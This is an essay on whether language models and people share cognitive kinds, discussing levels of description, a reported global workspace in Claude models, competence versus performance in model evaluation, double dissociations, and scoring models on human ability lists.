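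The results fit the prediction. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17% when it was 29. It decoded messages in a simple cipher 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence, and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated the tests on o1, an early OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. o1 did much better than earlier models, especially on unusual versions of common tasks, such as making an acronym from the second letter of each word. But it was still more accurate when the answer was likely or the task was common, and it used fewer reasoning tokens in those cases.

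In a shift cipher, each letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Prabhakar and colleagues that GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B decoded common shifts, such as 13 places, better than rare ones. Instructions produced by the paper's own method helped most with rare shifts, possibly because they explained how to continue from Z to A. If so, the models could follow the procedure but didn't reliably use it unprompted.

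All of these models are old, and a newer one might get every item right. It could still be somewhat sensitive to likely text, though, so it would be worth checking whether unlikely answers still take more reasoning.

These findings don't show that next-word prediction is the only problem a model solves. Millière and Buckner call the inference that it is the "redescription fallacy". Natural selection shaped our brains by favouring reproduction, but the woman at the till is trying to find out what she owes. Anything that predicted text perfectly would have to add, at least when the text contained correct sums. So when someone asks Haiku for a sum, "adding" describes what it is doing better than "predicting the next word" does, though the training goal helps to predict where it will go wrong.

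The computational level therefore explains less than it first seems to. The woman and GPT-4 may both be solving the same problem, counting a list, but she is unlikely to find 30 letters so much easier to count than 29. To predict that difference, we need to know both what the problem is and how each system came to solve it the way it does.

### How alike two procedures must be

In the 1980s, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn set a strict standard for when two systems run the same algorithm. They are "strongly equivalent" if they go through the same steps and build those steps from the same basic operations. The woman and the cash register would probably fail, since she can recall 6 + 9 in one step and the register needs several operations. A child who adds by counting would not match her either. The standard is useful for testing a computer model of the mind, but it is too strict to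 define a kind that includes everyone who can add.

A very loose standard doesn't work either, because any two procedures that return a sum have something in common. We need a reason for where we set the standard, as we do for the grain of a functional description. A sensible test is whether the steps two procedures share explain a finding we want to extend from one to the other.

Ku and colleagues give the example of models that process both images and text. These models easily find an object that stands out from everything around it. When they have to look for a combination of features, such as a red square among red circles and blue squares, they get worse as the number of objects grows. They also misreport which colour went with which shape. People do these things too, especially when they have to take in a scene quickly. Ku and colleagues attribute this to interference between items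 that share features, which may also cause the fan effect. That loose similarity is enough to predict one type of mistake, even if the models' and people's procedures differ in every other way.

When adding, the woman and Haiku share the step of finding the last digit. They find the tens differently, and this affects which wrong answers each is likely to give and how well each handles long numbers. A psychologist interested in either effect should put them in separate algorithmic kinds. Someone studying how memorized sums help with larger ones might have reason to group them together.

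Current models can also write out a sum in columns. The written steps then follow the woman's algorithm, while some other process, perhaps rotation, produces each digit. The woman similarly follows a rule for the columns and relies on memory within each one. At the level of the written steps, she and the model may use the same algorithm.

To establish this, we would have to know that the written steps produce the answer. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that the final answers of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, don't always result from its written reasoning. An experimenter could change one carried digit halfway through a sum and see whether the answer changes with it. If it doesn't, the columns are more like Haiku's explanation than like the woman's working.

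### Why few people choose the hardware

Developers can run the same model on two makes of chip. If the physical level settled the kind, moving Haiku between them could give it a new kind of addition, even though it would make the same mistakes for the same reasons. A detailed physical standard would also put the woman and her sister in different kinds. Rejecting Haiku's addition only because it runs on chips would be mechanistic chauvinism, which means dismissing a capacity merely because it works differently from ours.

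The lowest-level description also explains very little. Millière and Buckner (2024) point out in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that we could in principle write an entire language model as one enormous mathematical function and still have no useful explanation of what it does in a particular case.

The physical level of a language model isn't obvious. Ku and colleagues place its units, weights and circuits at the implementation level, by analogy with neurons. But these are parts of a program that any suitable chip could run, and researchers often discover an algorithm by tracing a circuit. Someone who says that Haiku differs from us "in implementation" might mean that it runs on silicon or that it finds the tens digit of a sum by estimating, and only the estimating helps to predict its mistakes.

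Hardware can still matter indirectly by making some algorithms easier to run than others. According to some theories, consciousness requires a biological brain or a particular physical structure, but those theories are about experience, not addition.

### A workspace in Claude

Two systems can also resemble each other in their overall organization, which doesn't fit neatly into any of Marr's levels. In July 2026 researchers at Anthropic reported a possible case, starting from global workspace theory. The theory holds that the brain has many specialized processes that mostly work separately, and that a small amount of information enters a shared workspace where they can all use it. That information is what we can talk about and reason with deliberately, while most of what the brain does, such as keeping us upright, goes on without it.

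Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5. They developed a technique called the Jacobian lens to find the words that a model is ready to say, whether or not it says them. For each layer $\ell$, they computed

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

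Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the model's internal vector at layer $\ell$ for token $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the last layer's vector for the same token or a later one. The derivative measures how a small change in the first alters the second. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over a thousand prompts so that the result would reflect a general readiness to say a word rather than the word's use in one text. They call the part of the model's activity that these words can describe the "J-space". It accounted for at most a tenth of the variation in activity.

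Finding information inside a network doesn't show that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner imagine throwing wooden letters into a pond and reading the word from the ripples, which wouldn't mean that the pond represented the word. To test for use, Gurnee and colleagues changed the contents of the J-space. When they asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appeared in the J-space although it was in neither the question nor the answer. They replaced it with "ant", and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions that needed an unstated step like this, such swaps redirected Sonnet 4.5's answer 70% of the time.

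Only some of the model's behavior depends on the J-space. When Gurnee and colleagues gave it a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space, the model said the language was French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked. Suppressing the strongest J-space contents barely changed performance on multiple-choice tests but reduced it to near zero on questions with an unstated step. The suppression hurt performance on mathematics problems less when the model could write out its working, presumably because the intermediate results were then on the page.

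The arithmetic results were mixed. When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the lens's readings in successively later layers. That looks like a person working through the steps in her head. But swaps of number words often failed. The model may handle small numbers outside the workspace, or the lens may not detect how it represents them. So we can't tell from the study whether a model's method for finding a single sum is any more available to it than Haiku's was.

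Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory that inspired the work, called the result a landmark and accepted many of the parallels, but asked for better evidence of "ignition", the sudden, all-or-nothing way information enters the human workspace. Gurnee and colleagues then gave the model blends of two country names. In the early layers its activity followed the proportions of the blend, but from a little over a third of the way through it settled sharply on one country. Capacity is harder to compare. The J-space holds about 25 active words, whereas most estimates of human working memory are three or four items. But many of the 25 words are variations on one idea, and in a later analysis the number of separate ideas was around six.

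The evidence has important limits. The lens finds only concepts that have a single-token name, and it doesn't show how the model connects them, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" appear as a list. Gurnee and colleagues didn't find the separate specialized processes that the theory describes in the brain. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's study of its own models, though Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

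The largest difference is that the human workspace keeps its contents active through loops between brain areas, while a language model has no such loops within a single pass through its layers. Dehaene and Naccache consider this a key difference, although they think other physical details, such as whether the workspace has its own type of cell, are largely irrelevant to whether machines can be conscious. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that stacked layers may serve the same function as the loops, so the contrast may be "an implementational detail rather than a difference in kind".

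Both views depend on what we expect the loops to explain. If we want to explain how a system holds 21 in mind while it moves on to the next step, stacked layers seem to be enough. But the loops also let a person develop a thought indefinitely without putting it into words, and they keep the brain active when nothing is happening around it. A model has to write tokens to continue beyond its last layer, and it does nothing between prompts. Someone studying mind-wandering therefore can't treat the loops as a mere implementation detail.

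If the results hold up, people and these models share a way of organizing information that the cash register lacks, even though the register's algorithm for adding is closer to the woman's than the models' is. That gives us some reason to expect similar effects when people or models have to combine several facts silently, but no reason to expect them to add the same way.

### Kinds relative to levels

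Perhaps no level settles the kind, because each level has its own kinds. On this pluralist view, the woman, the register and Haiku all belong to the computational kind of adders. The woman and the register also belong to an algorithmic kind that excludes Haiku, at least when it answers without writing anything down. The woman and some newer models may share an organizational kind. These groupings are equally real as long as each supports its own predictions.

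This fits how scientists work. Neuroscientists look for mechanisms at many levels, from the chemistry of single cells to the processes behind memory, and don't have to choose one as the true level. It also fits Khalidi's view that natural kinds can overlap. And it explains how people who know the same facts about Haiku can disagree about whether it adds as we do, since they may be comparing it with us at different levels.

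A drawback of pluralism is that "Is it the same kind?" has no single answer. This is easy to accept for addition, because we can say which level we mean, but harder for understanding, where nobody has agreed on a description of the problem, let alone the algorithm. Two people could accept every finding about a model and every pluralist grouping and still disagree about whether it understands a sentence, because the word "understands" doesn't specify a level.

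Pluralism can also be too permissive. Any two systems match under some descriptions and differ under others, so a pluralist who accepted every level would never have to say that two systems differ in any way that matters. Requiring kinds to be projectible rules out most of the empty ones. It also makes the computational kind "adder" look rather weak, since little follows from being an adder beyond what follows from arithmetic.

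A pluralist has to give up, for models, some inferences that we make about people without noticing. A teacher who sees a pupil get twenty two-digit sums right will expect her to be able to add three-digit numbers, because the teacher knows which method the class has learned. The same twenty correct answers from a model don't support that prediction unless someone has traced the model's method.

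## Fair tests and human-centred bias

We can infer less from a language model's answers, right or wrong, than from a pupil's. A pupil who gets twenty sums wrong probably hasn't learned the method, but a model may have failed for a reason unrelated to addition, such as the required answer format.

Linguists deal with a similar problem by separating competence from performance, a distinction Noam Chomsky drew in 1965. Millière (2024) explains in *Language Models as Models of Language* that Chomsky attributed people's ability to produce and understand an unlimited number of sentences to unconscious grammatical rules. These rules are a person's competence, and she still has them when her performance is poor, such as when she gets lost halfway through a long sentence. Critics have often used the distinction to argue that language models capture how people use language but not the knowledge behind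 it.

In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction between competence and performance to comparisons between people and machines. He defined competence as the knowledge inside a system and performance as its observable behaviour. Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, avoid the word "knowledge" because someone might object that only people know things. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

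Competence and performance show a double dissociation, meaning that each can occur without the other. A student can pass an exam by cheating without understanding the subject, or understand it and fail because of panic. Millière and Rathkopf complain that people who study language models nearly always consider that a model might succeed without competence, but hardly ever that a competent model might fail.

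A failure is weaker evidence of incompetence when competent systems would often fail too. Suppose, for illustration, that competent models fail a test one time in ten and incompetent ones nine times in ten. A failure then favours incompetence by nine to one. But if the answer format makes competent models fail eight times in ten, the same failure favours incompetence by only nine to eight. Similarly, a success is weak evidence of competence if an incompetent model could have memorized the answers.

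### How a competent model can fail

An auxiliary factor is something outside the tested capacity that lowers performance on the test. For example, an animal may ignore a mark on its face in a mirror because it doesn't care about the mark, rather than because it can't recognize itself. Millière and Rathkopf call it "auxiliary oversight" to assume that a model's failure always shows that it lacks the capacity. They describe at least three kinds of auxiliary factor in language models.

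Some auxiliary demands come from the task. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank used two methods to test whether models are sensitive to grammar. In one, they showed a model "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and asked which was the better sentence. In the other, they compared the probabilities that the model gave to the two sentences. The second method often gave better results, so asking the question adds a demand that lowers performance. That demand is auxiliary because a system can follow grammar without being able to judge sentences explicitly, as small children do.

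A language model is sometimes limited by how much it can compute while answering, and it can often overcome this by writing out its reasoning first. An experiment by Jonas Geiping and colleagues suggests that extra computation can help even without writing. They built a model that can repeat an internal step as often as the user likes before it produces any text. It had to complete a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". After a few repetitions it preferred "jars", and after more it preferred the correct answer, "glow sticks".

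Finally, one mechanism can interfere with another, much as a bilingual child may miss a word in one language because the other interferes. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained small networks on addition that wraps around to zero at a fixed number, as on a clock. A network could develop a general circuit for these sums and still do badly on new ones, because answers it had memorized earlier in training still affected its output. It did better once further training had removed them. This is the most convincing of the examples because the evidence for competence came from inside the network and was independent of the low score it was meant to explain away.

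### Nested sentences

In "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red", the verb "holds" goes with "man" and "are" goes with "keys". In *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2022) stopped such sentences before each verb and compared the probabilities that models gave to the verb's singular and plural forms. The English models were four sizes of GPT-2 and two of RoBERTa, all small and early.

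The models were almost always right about the inner verb without "near the cabinet", but fell below chance when those words were added. GPT-2 did so only when the inner subject was singular and the nouns on either side of it were plural, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets". A model scores below chance when it picks the wrong verb more often than the right one, so the plural nouns presumably led to the errors. In an earlier experiment, people also found the inner verb harder than the outer one but stayed above chance. Lakretz and colleagues concluded that these models' syntactic processing is brittle compared with people's.

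Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people in that experiment had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. He tested two versions of another model, Chinchilla, with a few example sentences in the prompt. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) reports that with two examples, the smaller version did at least as well as people and the larger one did better on almost every structure. Both improved further with eight examples. They also handled deeper nesting than the people had faced. Both versions were larger than any GPT-2 model, so the examples may not explain the whole difference, but the original failure no longer supports a general conclusion about this type of network.

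A model could also pick the right verb without following the structure of the sentence. In *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025) wrote pairs of sentences with one to six nested clauses. Both sentences in a pair had the same structure, but one was plausible ("The cat that the dog chased meowed") and the other wasn't ("The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail"). They then asked models who did what. On the easiest questions about six-clause sentences, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 80.9% right when the sentence was plausible and 43.0% when it wasn't. With extended thinking, which lets it reason in writing first, it got 94.6% and 91.9%.

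So Claude relied heavily on what usually happens in the world when it answered without the reasoning, but could mostly work out the structure with it. One could say that a limit on computation had been hiding its competence. But working out a sentence on paper, as a linguistics student does, may be a different ability from the quick, unconscious one Chomsky had in mind, and a model that has the first ability doesn't necessarily have the second.

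On the hardest questions about these sentences, Claude scored only about 60% even with extended thinking. But some of those questions are odd. For "The dog that the mailman startled barked", one question is what consequence the dog's involvement had, and the expected answer is "none". A wrong answer might show only that the model had misunderstood the question. The human comparison used only 24 volunteers, who each saw one sentence. Their accuracy on plausible sentences fell from 83% with one nested clause to 39% with three, then rose to 72% with four, but each of those figures is based on only 18 answers. The models were from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well do better.

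### Letter-string analogies

Douglas Hofstadter introduced letter-string puzzles in the 1970s to study analogy in a simple setting. For example, if "abc" becomes "abd", what should "ghi" become? Most people say "ghj". In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) gave these puzzles and other analogy problems to people and to a version of GPT-3. The model matched or beat people in most settings.

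Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then put the letters of the alphabet in a new order or replaced them with symbols, so that "the next letter" meant the next one in the new order. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) reports that people generally coped and the GPT models struggled. People also coped when the missing number in a grid puzzle was not in the usual bottom-right corner, and the models again did worse.

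*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) gives the reasoning behind such tests. A general procedure should work about as well when the conditions change, while one that depends on the usual conditions should do worse. But a drop alone doesn't prove much. Models did worse at arithmetic in base 9 than in base 10, and most people would too. Lewis and Mitchell's result is stronger evidence because people were tested on the same unfamiliar alphabets and their performance dropped less.

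Webb and his colleagues replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) that models can handle the new alphabets too. Finding the next letter in a scrambled alphabet requires counting positions, which the models of the time did badly unless they could run code. On this view, the models could reason by analogy and failed because of the counting. Millière and Rathkopf find this plausible and add that people can look back at the alphabet as they go. But the model also has the alphabet in its context, so the difference would have to be in how well people and models can count along it.

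Finding the next letter may also be part of the analogy, since reasoning by analogy arguably includes applying the rule to unfamiliar material. If a code interpreter does the counting, the model still has to discover the rule and express it in code, which seems to be most of what the puzzle was meant to test. An experimenter could check whether the model has found the rule by asking it to state the rule without applying it.

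Later results come mainly from fairly small open models. In *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025), Llama 3.1 70B became less accurate the more the alphabet differed from the normal one. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested a small Qwen and a Gemma on the normal alphabet. After two examples, both could usually change the last letter to the next one in the alphabet. They were worse at changing the first letter to the previous one, as when "bcd" becomes "acd". Gemma got the first letter right only 23.6% of the time, although it always copied the unchanged last letter correctly. Either it failed to infer the rule or it couldn't step backwards through the alphabet. Asking it which letter comes before K would help distinguish these explanations.

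The leading models of 2026 can number the letters of a scrambled alphabet in writing before they answer. If counting was the obstacle, they should now do about as well with scrambled alphabets as with the normal one. If they count correctly and still fail, Lewis and Mitchell were probably right.

### Competence without sameness of kind

Mechanistic chauvinism is a mistake about a model's successes, whereas auxiliary oversight is a mistake about its failures. Millière and Rathkopf describe mechanistic chauvinism as the tendency to treat any substantial difference from the human strategy as evidence that a model's solution isn't general, even when the model does as well as people or better. It resembles what Cameron Buckner calls anthropofabulation, which combines a human-centred definition of some ability with an exaggerated idea of how good people are at it. For example, someone might say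 that a model can't reason because irrelevant details sometimes sway it, overlooking that they sometimes sway people too.

They argue that competence depends on how general and flexible a procedure is, and their example is addition. A network that has learned a general procedure for adding is competent even if no human adds that way, whereas a look-up table of memorized sums isn't, because it can't handle a sum it doesn't contain.

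This seems right about competence, though generality comes in degrees. Few people can add thirty-digit numbers in their heads, for example. We have to say which sums a competent adder should manage, and the answer shouldn't depend on whether the adder is a person or a machine.

But Millière and Rathkopf also sum up chauvinism as the view that "all cognitive kinds are *human* cognitive kinds", which conflates a claim about competence with a claim about cognitive kinds. A system is competent if it meets a standard, whereas a cognitive kind has to be projectible, meaning that what we learn about some members supports predictions about others. A chess program and a grandmaster are both competent at chess. Grandmasters remember positions from real games far better than random arrangements of the same pieces, but nobody expects this of the program, which stores both equally well. One can therefore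 say, without being a chauvinist, that a model is fully competent at something and that its competence belongs to a different kind from ours.

The nested sentences may be a case of this. Lappin links the models' success to their nearly perfect access to everything in their context, whereas people have limited memory and must filter things out. He also describes an experiment in which people and models rated how natural sentences sounded. When there was no picture, GPT-4o's ratings correlated closely with people's, at 0.89. In earlier work, reading some text first had pushed people's ratings towards the middle of the scale. Seeing a picture first had little or no such effect on people, but it did affect models' ratings, including those of the small model Qwen2.5-7B. Someone who relied on the agreement about sentences without pictures would have made the wrong prediction about sentences with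 them.

Millière and Rathkopf also argue against including the physical implementation of a human ability in its definition. Under such a definition, language models would lack the ability simply because they run on silicon, and no experiment could show otherwise. Millière and Rathkopf think evidence should settle the question, so they conclude that we should compare people and models at the level of algorithms rather than hardware.

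The argument works against anyone who defines addition in terms of neurons before looking at any models, but it works less well if research led them to that definition. The definition of a diamond rules out cubic zirconia because chemists discovered what diamonds are made of. If scientists found that some human capacity depended on a physical property of neurons, it would be reasonable to define the capacity by that property. Definitions that don't mention hardware can also settle the question in advance. Defining addition as carrying excludes Haiku, for example, and defining understanding as whatever produces good answers includes every successful model.

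Millière and Rathkopf would start from human abilities without letting them limit the inquiry. They would treat these abilities as what Ali Boyle calls "investigative kinds" and revise the categories as researchers learn how models work. This might eventually produce a new set of cognitive kinds for explaining what machines do well and badly. One candidate might be "what a model can do without writing anything down", which would group small sums with verb agreement, although psychologists have had little reason to group those two in people. Such a category would be useful if it predicted which tasks a model would fail without written reasoning. It would also mean that a fair test of machine abilities could lead researchers to classify them separately from human abilities.

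### When to stop making excuses

A defender of a model could explain away every failure by naming another auxiliary factor. No result would then count against the claim that the model was competent, and the claim would be uninformative. Millière and Rathkopf, however, accept that failure is some evidence against competence. They object only to treating it as conclusive.

They also decide whether a factor is auxiliary by finding the cause of the failure and asking whether it lies in the parts that produce success. This is sensible, but it requires us to know which parts belong to the mechanism for the capacity. As Craver argued, that depends partly on what we want to explain. For example, Webb would leave counting out of the mechanism for analogy, but a critic could include it.

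An excuse is more credible if we can test it apart from the failure it explains. If a model fails at analogies because it can't count, it should also miscount a scrambled alphabet when no analogy is involved, and it should solve the analogy once someone has numbered the letters for it. Its mistakes should look like miscounts, such as answers that are one place off. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) describes wrong answers that a counting problem wouldn't explain, in which the solver replaces the last letter with a fixed character instead of the next letter in the alphabet.

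Help that removes an auxiliary factor should not also supply the ability being tested. Examples in a prompt can show a model what the task is, but they can also teach it how to do the task. Lampinen's comparison was fair in this respect, because the people had also received training. To show that the models had the competence before seeing the examples, he would need further evidence, such as an improvement from examples that contained no nesting.

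We should also decide in advance what the "ideal conditions" in the definition of competence include. If we can allow more examples, more reasoning and more tools after each failure, nearly any system will eventually pass. We should be willing to allow people whatever we allow the model, including pencil and paper.

Evidence from inside a model can help when its behaviour is ambiguous. GPT-4 counted 30 letters far better than 29. A defender could say that it has a sound counting procedure, but that its tendency to give common answers interferes. That would be a good explanation if researchers found the counting circuit and showed that the model counted correctly when they suppressed that tendency. Until someone does this, it is simpler to suppose that GPT-4 had no reliable way of counting.

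### Bias in the other direction

Anthropomorphism means attributing human qualities to a system without enough evidence. Millière and Rathkopf think it may be more irresponsible than the opposite error, human-centred bias, and suspect that researchers fall into that bias by trying to avoid anthropomorphism.

A test designed for people relies on what we already know about people. When someone correctly answers a question about a nested sentence, we assume, usually correctly, that she followed the sentence. If nobody had tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on implausible sentences, its 80.9% on plausible ones would have looked like the same ability. Factors other than the ability being tested can therefore raise a score as well as lower it, and anyone who looks for reasons to excuse a model's failures should look just as hard for reasons to discount its successes.

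Looking inside the model doesn't remove this risk, because researchers can give a human name to a circuit that contributes little to what the model does.

Gilestro (2026), in *The Mimicry Trap: How We Define Intelligence to Exclude Inconvenient Minds*, worries more about people who are too quick to deny intelligence. He describes sceptics who admit that a performance is impressive but dismiss it as mere imitation, and finds this pattern in the eighteenth-century reception of the enslaved poet Phillis Wheatley, in the study of animals and in debates about language models. The signs include never saying what evidence would change one's mind, holding one group to a stricter standard, and changing the criteria when that group meets them. The same signs are just as useful for spotting enthusiasts who explain away every failure.

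Another of his signs is dismissing a performance because of the mechanism behind it. This sign must be applied carefully, because mechanisms sometimes give us good reason for doubt. It is chauvinistic to object to Haiku's addition only because the model estimates the tens where a person would carry. But the claim that its estimate will be too rough for thirty-digit sums is a prediction about its competence, which anyone can test by giving the model long sums and no room to write.

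## What uneven abilities show

Even a fair test may show that a language model is excellent at one task and poor at another that most people find no harder. Neuropsychologists have long inferred separate mechanisms from uneven abilities, but they compare people with other people. Uneven abilities are weaker evidence that a model works differently from us, because the comparison is between people and a machine.

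### Two patients with opposite memory problems

H.M., the patient who could not retain new events after his surgery, could still repeat six digits forwards and five backwards, so his short-term memory was normal. Another patient, K.F., could recall only the first of two digits after a severe head injury, yet he committed new material to long-term memory normally. The two cases show a double dissociation, since each patient kept an ability that the other had lost.

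In the 1960s the leading theory held that information reached long-term memory only through short-term memory. H.M.'s case fitted this theory, because he might have lost something that only long-term storage needs, but K.F.'s didn't. Davies (2010) recounts in *Double Dissociation* that when Elizabeth Warrington first suggested what was wrong with K.F., her colleague Tim Shallice told her it was theoretically impossible. K.F.'s case pushed psychologists towards theories with a second route into long-term memory.

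H.M. alone would have been weaker evidence, because one task may be harder than the other. If a patient can read common words but not rare ones, nobody infers that the brain has a separate system for rare words. A second patient with the reverse pattern usually rules out a difference in difficulty as the explanation, but only if each patient outperforms the other on one of the tasks. Suppose a single system does both tasks, and that as damage to it increases, performance on task B declines steadily, while performance on task A hardly changes at first and then collapses. A patient with mild damage will then be better at A than at B, and a patient with severe damage will be better at B than at A, but the patient with severe damage won't outperform the other on either task.

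The inference also assumes that the mind consists of somewhat independent parts, that damage removes parts without adding new ones, and that everyone had the same parts before their injuries.

Even with these assumptions, a double dissociation doesn't prove that two tasks use separate mechanisms. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* (Chater and Ganis, 1991) gives the example of blisters. A blister in one place can stop someone throwing a javelin but not climbing a rope, and a blister slightly further along can do the reverse, though both activities use the same hand. The paper also describes damaging a simple electrical system piece by piece, and argues that double dissociations typically won't reveal a system's parts. David Plaut found a double dissociation in an artificial network that read words aloud. Removing 20% of one set of connections mostly damaged its reading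 of abstract words, and removing 70% of another set mostly damaged its reading of concrete words, even though all the connections helped with both.

Davies accepts these examples but thinks they refute a claim that few neuropsychologists made. Separate mechanisms are often the best explanation of a double dissociation, and K.F.'s case was good evidence against the old theory, though not proof on its own.

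### Comparing a person with a machine

When a person and a language model each do better than the other at something, a difference in mechanism is only one of several possible explanations. They have also learned different things, and auxiliary factors such as the answer format may affect only one of them. If one woman speaks French, another plays chess, and neither can do both, nobody concludes that their brains work differently, because they have learned different things.

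The comparison can still show that one ability doesn't require another. Two abilities may nearly always go together in people because the same brain areas support both, or because schools teach both. If a machine has only one of them, the link isn't necessary, and we shouldn't rely on it when we test machines. For example, someone who can define a concept can usually apply it, but we can't assume this of a model.

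To use the neuropsychologists' method on a model, researchers would have to damage the same model in different places. This has some advantages over studying patients, because every copy of the model has the same parts and a network with fixed weights can't reorganize itself after the damage. But a single result is only half of a double dissociation. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed Claude's workspace, for example, the model failed on questions with an unstated step but not on multiple-choice tests. The questions with an unstated step may just have been harder. The evidence would be more convincing if damage elsewhere had the reverse effect, though even then Plaut's network is a reason for caution.

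### Language and thought

In people, language and thought are partly separate abilities. Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, review brain scans in which a network of areas responds when people hear, read or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, reason logically or think about other people's minds. Some people with global aphasia, who have lost nearly all their language, can still play chess and solve arithmetic problems.

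Mahowald and colleagues distinguish formal linguistic competence (getting the form of language right) from functional linguistic competence (using language to do things in the world). Functional competence also requires reasoning, knowledge, keeping track of a situation and social understanding. They judged that the models of the time had nearly human formal competence in English. One model trained on roughly as many words as a child hears scored 86% on a grammar test, compared with 89% for people. But functional competence was patchy: models could use a sentence such as "the better the syntax, the better the semantics" correctly, yet had trouble inferring that if the syntax is better, the semantics is too.

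A person with aphasia and a fluent model that reasons badly don't form a double dissociation, though they resemble one, because only the patient is evidence about how the human brain divides up its work. The model's poor reasoning also doesn't show that it has separate mechanisms for grammar and reasoning, since it might use one mechanism that has learned grammar better.

The gap in performance has narrowed a lot since then. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports that the best scores on standard tests of mathematics, programming and science kept rising until 2025, with different tests passing 90% at different times. Many of these tests require the kind of formal reasoning that Mahowald and colleagues found unreliable. Their broader argument may still be right, because they doubted only that learning to predict words would be enough. They noted that developers were already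 adding other kinds of training and connecting models to outside tools.

They also suggested that a model might need separate mechanisms to master both competences. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) looked for these mechanisms by identifying the circuits that five models used for ten tasks. The circuits for formal tasks overlapped little with those for functional tasks or with one another, so there was no sign of a single language network like the one in the brain. But when the researchers tested whether the circuit for one task could perform another, the formal and functional tasks separated to some extent, so the models may have some shared mechanisms for grammar. These results are better evidence of how the models are organized than the earlier gap in scores.

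### Scoring models on a human list of abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this, Hendrycks and colleagues adapted tests based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which divides human intelligence into broad abilities and many narrower ones. Psychologists developed the theory from a century of data on how people's test scores correlate. Hendrycks and colleagues scored two OpenAI models on ten abilities, each worth 10 points.

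| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 closed the gaps in mathematics and in reading and writing, and most of the gap in reasoning. It still failed a task that requires working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback. It made no progress on long-term storage, and it often invented facts when retrieving information.

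The gaps in GPT-4's and GPT-5's abilities have different causes. GPT-4 scored zero for vision because the tested version couldn't take in images, so we can learn little about its reasoning from that score. Both models scored zero for moving a mouse pointer quickly. GPT-4 also had trouble with the letters inside words, presumably because it read text as tokens. GPT-5 also reads text as tokens but passed the same tests, so a gap can close even when the feature that seemed to cause it remains.

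Long-term storage is the clearest case of a gap that comes from the mechanism. Because a model's weights are fixed in use, it would need help, such as an outside store of notes, to pass a test of recalling a grocery list from an earlier conversation. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", in which a strength in one area makes up for a weakness in another, and they apply the term to using a long context in place of long-term memory. Discounting these workarounds is reasonable if we want to know what the model can do by itself, but an assessment of the whole product should include the notes.

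Long-term memory also shows that a machine can have one ability without another that accompanies it in people. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces a list of 16 broad human abilities in which long-term storage and retrieval are a single ability, though more recent versions of the theory separate them in people as well. The models could retrieve a great deal that they had learned in training but could store nothing new. The profile leaves out six physical or sensory abilities on the list, such as smell and touch, on which any language model would presumably do badly.

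The total depends even more on such choices. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the theory of human abilities wasn't designed to judge AI, and that the people who applied it to AI chose how to adapt the tests and weight the results. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that other weights would be reasonable and recommend reporting the whole profile. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that general intelligence requires being at least adequate in every area, and compares models using several kinds of average. A geometric mean, for example, would reduce GPT-5's overall score from 57 to 0 because it scored zero for storage.

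These scores are already old. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave profiles only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Between November 2025 and June 2026, six models in turn set a new record on an index of overall capability from the research organization Epoch AI. The last, Claude Fable 5, scored 162, compared with 126 for GPT-4. The index shows that models have improved overall, but we can't tell from it whether their abilities have become more even or which of GPT-5's remaining gaps have closed.

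### Whether the same score means the same thing

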